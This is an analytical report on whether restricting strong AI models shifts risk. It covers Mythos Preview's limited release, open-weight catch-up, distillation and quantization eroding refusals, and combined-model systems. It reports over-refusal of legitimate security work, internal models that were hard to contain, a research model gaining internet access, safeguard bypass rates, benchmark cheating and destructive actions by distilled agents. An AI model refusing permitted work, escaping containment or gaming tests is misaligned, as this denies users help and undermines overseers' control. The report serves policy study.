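Attackers are even less likely than security teams to report being refused. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filters block 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. The filters would stop 95 malicious requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones. Nearly all the complaints would come from defenders, even though the filters blocked almost every malicious request. Whether blocking the legitimate requests is justified depends on how much harm the 95 malicious ones would have done, and on how many of the people behind them got the same help elsewhere.

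Developers could supply some of the missing data from their own records. They could count the approved security users whose work the filters had blocked before they applied for approval, which would give a minimum for the number of professionals wrongly blocked. They could also count the blocked accounts they later closed for hacking, which would give a rough minimum for the number of attackers the filters had interrupted. Both counts would miss anyone who left for an open-weight model after the first refusal.

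## Release records of models kept for developers and selected partners

Ng's team could open accounts with the companies whose models refused them, but for two months in 2026 most security teams had no access to Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. The dates of later releases show how long that head start lasted.

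### Who got access

Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). There were about 50 partners at first. Anthropic added roughly 150 more on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the additions, estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

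Organizations without access could still benefit. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even if it has never used Mythos Preview. Such fixes address part of Commey's worry about scattered defenders, but they don't correct mistakes in a hospital's own network.

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives an AI model a flawed program and its patch, and the model must write a working attack. Attackers have the same materials once a vendor publishes an update, so a hospital that installs updates months late could be in more danger in the meantime.

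### What Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a slightly earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The numbers shrank quickly between finding a flaw and fixing it:

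- Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical.
- Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as that serious.
- Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, some of them unchecked because the maintainers preferred it that way.
- Maintainers had patched 75.

Anthropic counted patches for 14% of the reported flaws. It counted early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get, and it probably missed some patches that nobody announced. But several maintainers were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch.

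Giving more people the model in April would have done little for these projects, because they already had more flaws than they could fix and needed time to work through them. Companies repairing their own code, however, could get a lot done without Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

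The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, gave the maintainers one minor flaw and four false alarms.

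If the jump was mainly in exploits, withholding the model delayed attackers more than defenders outside Glasswing, because an attacker needs a working exploit and a defender can often fix a flaw without one. Exploits also help defenders, since they prove that a flaw is real and save reviewers time. Still, Commey's worked example treats the model as equally useful to both sides, and Epoch AI's findings suggest that in this case it wasn't.

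### How long the lead lasted

Within weeks, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, another American company, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI places GPT-5.5 well behind the version of Mythos Preview that partners received.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that sent hacking requests to a weaker model. This ended the restriction for ordinary work after 63 days but left it in place for hacking, except for any users who could get past the filters.

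An attacker who wants to use a model without supervision has to wait for open weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran ExploitBench on several models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The score for GLM-5.3 comes from Zhipu's own model card, *GLM-5.3*.

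| Model | First access in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, 7 April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Public weights, 16 June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Public weights, planned for late July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Selected partners, 14 August; public weights planned two weeks later | 54.4% | Zhipu |

The lead on this benchmark lasted a little under five months. Zhipu pooled GLM-5.3's results over three revisions of each task, which can only raise a score, so the true gap is probably larger than three points.

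*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic article by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), also treats GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. Anthropic has a stake in this judgement, since a dangerous rival makes its own caution look wise. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, suggests otherwise. It uses a broader index and finds a gap of six to seven months. Counted back from late August, that gap puts open-weight models level with the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up.

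In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) declared the argument over in June. That was premature, because GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview, but the case was much stronger by September.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. This was a very short version of Commey's defender-first window. Two weeks is about as long as an open-source maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw, and it can't have been enough to fix many of the more than 2,400 flaws Zhipu says its models have found.

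The company objects to longer restrictions. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.3 makes those tools available to them, but its safeguards do little to keep attackers from using them too. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of the techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

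Other Chinese developers might hold models back for longer. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China may come to see such models as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. If it does, restrictions elsewhere would last longer, because the best substitutes have been Chinese.

### Benchmark scores and real attacks

Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can trigger known flaws, slightly ahead of Fable 5's 83.8%. This result shows very little because Epoch AI considers CyberGym almost saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. Zhipu also reports that on the harder ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of 869 flaws, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

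Long attacks are harder still. The security company Irregular tests models on scenarios in which each step depends on the one before. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but completed none of the scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. If the scenarios were the same and each got equally many attempts, GLM-5.3 could have completed at most 23% of its runs, by succeeding on every attempt at those three.

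The scores may also overstate how much a model would help an attacker break into a company's private software, because the model can't recall that code from training. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successes they examined. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code.

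There is still evidence that the improvement is real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding is consistent with Zhipu's own figures.

Simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, but that network has no active defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately left open.

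Attackers also have to know how to use a model. Security consultant Jason Baker told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits found in real attacks weren't very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). By August, researchers had linked open-source AI agents to an automated attack on Taiwan's government, so his assessment may already be out of date.

### Risk from internal use

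Researchers at the company test a withheld model, write code with it and may use it to help train the next one. Each use carries its own risk. Testers often switch safeguards off to see what the model can do, and a model used for coding needs access to the company's systems, where a bad change could be copied into later models.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face began with a test of this kind. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies the test as ExploitGym, which Zhipu later used for GLM-5.3.

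Outsiders have fewer chances to notice problems in a withheld model than in a public one, which thousands of customers and researchers examine every day. They depend on what the company chooses to share or what its staff disclose. Staff spoke up in Mills's Axios report of 24 November, for example. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and some of these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which concedes that withholding leaves much of this risk in place. The company added that it might slow down or hold back.

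OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it set out new rules for internal work:

- Frontier training runs have no live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
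- Staff must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable.
- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

The review before staff use matters most for risk shifting because without it, a model judged too dangerous to release could stay in daily use at the company. The review's value depends on whether reviewers ever reject a model, and OpenAI wrote the rules and can change them.

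Existing laws only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, which are exempt from public records requests. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face falls far below that threshold. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so whether it applies to a model that is only ever used internally is open to dispute.

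### The case for withholding

Even so, limited release gave Glasswing's partners and the maintainers they reported to almost five months to fix flaws before an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. How much this helped depends on how many fixes people had installed by the end of August, which the May figures are too early to show. If most of the 530 reported flaws were patched by then, the delay probably prevented some serious attacks.

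A developer can also monitor 200 organisations more closely than millions of users. Anthropic required its new partners to meet security standards before they got access, and it could investigate odd behaviour case by case. A thief who stole the model from a partner would escape this supervision, but would have far fewer places to steal it from.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Zhipu can't do this with GLM-5.3 because users have already downloaded copies. The model's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a single month.

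These advantages are strongest when outside defenders have the model. If a company keeps the model to itself, hospitals and software vendors get no head start unless the company's staff search other people's code for flaws, as Anthropic's did with open-source projects. Withholding the model still protects the public from misuse by customers, but the risk from internal use remains, and the delay does much less to make other people's software safer.

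## Tests and deployment data on small distilled models

GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview, is a very large model. Some of the same skills can also spread through models small enough to run on a laptop. Developers make many of these small models by distillation, and a small model may learn a large one's skills without its safeguards.

### How distillation works

The developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, often along with the reasoning. It then trains a smaller model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time, adjusting the student's weights to reduce its prediction errors.

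According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples curated with its DeepSeek-R1 model. These distilled models did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

People often also compress the student by storing each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

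Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions. It also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It warns that the resulting models would lack safeguards, but reports no test of this.

### Why skills transfer more easily than refusals

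Distillation can't transfer filters and account checks, because they run on the developer's servers, outside the model. A student model can learn something about reasoning from every worked maths problem, but it can learn the teacher's refusals only if the training data contain some. Refusals appear only in response to harmful requests, which a company that wants a good coding model has little reason to make.

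*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up benchmark skills but little of the triggered refusal, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token could inherit much more of it. A company that distils a rival's hosted model often has only the text to train on.

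DeepSeek's political refusals also failed to transfer in a test by CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT's student directly answered questions that its DeepSeek teacher had refused or had answered with the official line. The test covered 152 pairs of prompts and only one teacher and student, and CTGT didn't check ordinary safety refusals.

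Unsafe behavior may transfer more readily. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of an unsafe teacher behaved unsafely more often, by 34 percentage points in one setting, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. The students tended to take destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, but mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Results varied widely between training runs.

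Kimi K3 might be a real case of distillation passing on skills without safeguards, though it is far from small. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), state in a joint advisory on distillation that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so its output was probably added late in K3's training. Moonshot also decides which safeguards to train into its models.

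### Safety before and after distillation

A fair test compares the same small model before and after distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three students of 2 to 3 billion parameters that already refused most harmful requests. The students were trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, either in a chat format, with special markers that show who is speaking, or in plain text. The table gives the share of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, that each student complied with.

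| Student | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The last column shows that further training can weaken refusals even without a teacher. Ordinary training on the same data weakened Qwen's refusals slightly more than distillation did, but for Llama it accounts for less than half of the increase.

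Distillation did little damage to safety in several set-ups. Qwen's safety barely changed after distillation in plain text, and on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, every distilled student complied less than 6% of the time. The damage also nearly disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the teacher and student used different formats. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's format, but these results suggest that the combination of teacher and student formats matters. However, plain text improved the students' ordinary answers less than the chat format did.

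Teaching refusals directly can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's rose slightly, but repeated runs showed no significant change. About a third of o1-mini's responses were borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. When trained without those examples, two of the three models became safer than they had been before training.

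DeepSeek's own distilled models have mixed safety results. Researchers at China Unicom, a telecoms company, compared six of them with ordinary Qwen and Llama models on Chinese-language questions (Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). Four of the distilled models were worse than their comparison models at recognising risky content, and two were better. Four gave harmful answers less often, and two gave them more often. The smallest gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for its comparison model. The comparison models may not be the exact ones DeepSeek started from, so distillation may not explain all of these differences. Further training on about 50,000 examples made DeepSeek's models safer with little loss of reasoning ability.

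Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found a much larger drop. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the safety score fell from 80% for ordinary models to 20% for distilled reasoning models. But a developer can still train a safe student. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher that refused nearly everything taught students to refuse harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones.

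### Compressed copies

Compression alone can change what a model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the usual measure of answer quality stayed about the same or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine came from two 4-bit methods. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in versions that used a common family of formats with about 5 to 8 bits per weight.

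Other tests found smaller effects. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After using human labels to correct for measurement errors, they found that 4-bit compression raised harmful compliance by an average of 2.6 points. Counting refusals by keyword would have suggested a change of 4.7 points.

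Quantizing a model to 4 bits can make it either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that one 4-bit model became more willing to produce harmful content, a second complied with jailbreak prompts less often, by 10 percentage points, and a third showed no clear change. The second model also refused more harmless requests, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. None of the 8-bit copies showed a clear change. Kaya concludes that developers need to test each copy against its original, because neither the number of bits nor general ability predicts the result.

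The choice of model may affect refusals more than compression does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that refusal rates for harmful medical requests differed more between model families than between compressed and uncompressed versions. Meditron-7B, a medical model without general instruction training, refused only about 10% of these requests even before compression.

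### Downloads, business use and monitoring

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Qwen2.5 models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

The second figure is weak evidence about chatbots. Friedman’s *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that in July 2026 the most downloaded model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads. This model turns sentences into numbers so that a search engine can compare them, and it can't write text of any kind, including phishing emails.

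Download counts are an unreliable measure of use for chat models too. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that automated tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees, and a phone maker can build a model into every handset without adding a download for each phone.

There is less evidence from businesses. Albergotti reports that many are trying small distilled models because their bills from the leading labs have risen sharply, and that financial firms increasingly want to run such models in-house. Firms in regulated industries have been slow to approve models based on Chinese ones. Payment records like Ramp's would not show most of this use, because a firm that runs a free model on its own computers doesn't pay an AI company for it.

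UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a developer can't apply monitoring, filters or bans to every copy of a model once its weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognizes this difficulty and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on their models. A developer also can't report an incident it never hears about, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that small models are safe.

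### Rules based on training compute

When a model passes the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations, its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Below the threshold, developers mainly have to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers can skip much of the documentation.

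A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens needs about 7.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold. Training it further on 800,000 of a teacher's answers, averaging 5,000 tokens each, adds only about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. The student may learn a great deal from those answers, but they barely change its compute total. Under the Act's recitals, the computing used to generate training data also counts, but producing the answers takes far less computing than training the teacher did.

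The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Gomes's objection about small models is a special case of this argument.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination rather than which safeguards each model needs. Compute correlates with ability, and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. Özcan and colleagues also accept size as a rough guide, since much larger models are often more capable, but would base decisions about open release on evidence of safety.

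The Act partly addresses its critics' objections by allowing the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and its number of registered users. But someone who downloads a model from a public website may never register with its developer, so counting registered users works best for hosted services.

### Low risk across many uses

Critics of thresholds worry about total exposure. Suppose a large model causes 10 harmful incidents per million uses and people use it a million times. Small models cause only one incident per million uses, but people use them 50 million times. The large model then causes 10 incidents and the small ones cause 50.

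This treats all incidents as equally serious. That may be reasonable for scam messages, which many small models can write, but not for a complex cyberattack that only the large model can carry out. If a small model can't do a task at all, its risk per use for that task is zero, and the total risk stays zero however many people use it.

The example also doesn't show that restricting the large model would be a mistake. If the restriction prevents all 10 of the large model's incidents but causes only a tenth of the small models' use, it adds only five incidents. It would increase total harm only if it caused more than a fifth of the small models' use.

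### Whether restrictions caused the spread

Nobody knows that fraction. Besides being cheap, small models respond quickly, can run offline and let organizations keep confidential data on their own computers. A bank that wants a private model for pricing options would want one even if Claude never refused anything.

Restrictions are more closely connected to distillation by Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, links distillation to China's effort to offset American limits on chips. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there go through resellers. But distillation also saves time and money, and American labs that face no chip limits distil their own models for the same reason. Chinese companies might have distilled Claude anyway, and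 lifting the ban on access would have made it easier.

Withholding a model completely has the opposite effect on this route, because outsiders can't query it to collect answers. Someone could still steal the weights or get answers through an approved partner, but either is harder than opening thousands of accounts on a public service.

Researchers could separate these causes with better data. If refusals drive people to small models, a stricter filter on a hosted model should increase downloads of uncensored versions more than downloads of the original versions. Demand for privacy or lower prices should raise both. Researchers could also study hosted services that cut their prices but keep their rules, since people who left to save money should start to come back.

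The best comparison for distillation would be between companies that can legally buy access to a model and similar companies that can't. If both groups distil at about the same rate, cost is a likelier motive than lack of access. Developers already look for distillation in their traffic, so they may have the records to check this. But companies with legal access have less reason to use fake accounts, so they may be harder to distinguish from ordinary heavy users.

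## Benchmarks of systems built from several weaker models

A small model that can't do a whole task may still do part of it well. If several such models can share the work, withholding a strong model may prevent less than tests of each weaker model alone would suggest. In 2026, several companies began selling systems that combine models, and these systems' benchmark results give some idea of how close a group of models can come to a stronger one.

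### How a group of models shares a task

Suppose a shop owner wants a report on the electric bicycle market. A coordinator, usually a language model, breaks the job into parts. One model searches for news and company accounts, another extracts the sales figures, and a third writes and runs code to calculate trends. A fourth checks the figures against the sources and sends back any that don't match. The coordinator then combines the results into one report.

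In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, in which a group of models can produce a report that no single model could. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents rather than as one model.

Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" (2019) argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many limited services than from a single all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues add that the strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough and then need a way to coordinate them. Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argued in 2025 that most of an agent's steps are narrow and repetitive, so small models can handle them cheaply and leave the rest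 to a large one.

For risk shifting, these arguments about where AI is heading matter less than whether people can combine the models available today to match one they can't get.

### OpenRouter's Fusion

Fusion sends a question to several models at once, each with web search. A judge model lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and a final model uses this list to write one answer. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports OpenRouter's results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with about 39 grading criteria each.

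| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged by Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, merged by Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 twice, merged by Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, merged by Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
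| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |

The panel of three cheap models came within a point of Fable 5's score at half the cost. Fable 5's filters blocked seven of the tasks, and OpenRouter left those tasks out of Fable 5's score. If they had counted as failures, Fable 5 would have scored about 61%, below the panel.

However, Opus 4.8, an expensive model, wrote the cheap panel's final answers. Opus 4.8 also gained 6.7 points when it merged two of its own answers, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from generating two answers and comparing them. For someone who has lost access to a strong model, several attempts by one good substitute may therefore work well enough without a varied group of models.

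An earlier round of tests, in May, did not use an expensive helper. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, Thomas (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash merge the same three models' answers. The panel scored 63.8%, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.5, the best single model in that round. This may not show that weaker models can together beat a stronger one, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, a member of the panel, scored only 40.6% alone in May, about 20 points less than in June. If the June score is more accurate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was already about as good as GPT-5.5.

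Adding another model doesn't always help. When OpenRouter added Gemini 3.1 Pro to a pair of stronger models in May, scores fell in six of ten subject areas and the overall result barely changed.

OpenRouter, which sells Fusion, says the product isn't a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, because DRACO doesn't include the long tasks at which Fable 5 is strongest. A fused answer also often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

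### Sakana AI's Fugu

The Japanese company Sakana AI trains its coordinators to decide which model should do what. According to its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the basic version, Fugu, picks one model for each step. Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has a subtask, a model to do it and the earlier results that the model may read. In training, a plan earned one point if it led to the right answer, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong one, and nothing if it was unreadable.

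In one example of how checking can help, Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages, and GPT-5.5 reported that the server worked. Opus 4.8 then looked for problems and found that the test had reached a different server still running from earlier. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job correctly.

Fugu Ultra beat Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the models it coordinates, on seven of eleven benchmarks. It scored 73.7% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where the best of the three scored 69.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, its lead was only 0.2 points. It tied for the best score on one benchmark and scored slightly below the best on the other three.

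Those three were among the strongest public models at the time, so these results are little evidence about weak ones. But they suggest that people without access to the best model can come close to its performance by combining the next best. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's launch announcement, describes Fugu Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which it could use.

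The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* reports that critics of the first version complained of heavy token use, slow answers and poor results. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the next version gained up to 7.9 points after the company added newer models. A combined system therefore improves when its component models do, and it would probably improve more slowly if developers stopped releasing strong models.

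Version 2.0 is closer to a test of weaker models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* describes the system's pool as "open and specialized models" and says the system doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra aren't in the pool. The system had the best or joint best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which Sakana AI designed. It costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, slightly more than Opus 4.8.

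It is hard to tell how weak the component models are, though. The description could mean that the pool has no closed models, or only that Fugu Ultra could work without any particular one. *Fugu blends models task by task*, an article on the original release, notes that Sakana AI had not disclosed its methods for coordinating models or its training data.

The company also sells a version for security work, Fugu Cyber, which scored 86.9% on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 alone scored nearly as high, so combining models may have added little on this almost saturated test.

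Neither company built its product in response to the Fable 5 suspension. OpenRouter announced Fusion on 29 May, before Fable 5 came out, and Sakana AI's earlier announcement of a trial version, *Sakana Fugu*, compares the system with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the suspension gave Sakana AI a sales argument. In its launch announcement, the company promises that Fugu "dynamically routes around the disruption" if a provider restricts access.

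### Tasks on which teams do worse

Both companies compared a combined system with single models that had smaller computing budgets. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. Each team used models from one company. In some teams the agents worked separately, while others had a coordinator, debate between agents, or both.

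The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent, for the best and worst of these four designs.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across these and a sixth set of tasks, the average effect of using a team was very close to zero. Financial analysis suits teams because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, lay out the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, and it used up its budget on messages about the job.

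Kim and colleagues' results on a financial task allow a rough comparison of teams of weaker models with a stronger single model, although the study wasn't designed to make it. Single OpenAI models averaged 46.5% and single Google models 28.0%. Teams of Google models with a coordinator averaged 74.0%, so teamwork more than made up for the difference on this task, which divides well.

Using a team of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that teamwork will help less on any given task as models improve, although the statistical model behind this threshold explains less than half of the variation in results.

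Errors can also compound. If each step of a five-step task goes right 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time. A checker that fixes half of the errors raises this to 77%. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' logs that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. The effect on final results was much smaller, since teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error growth didn't significantly predict performance after they accounted for other differences between the teams.

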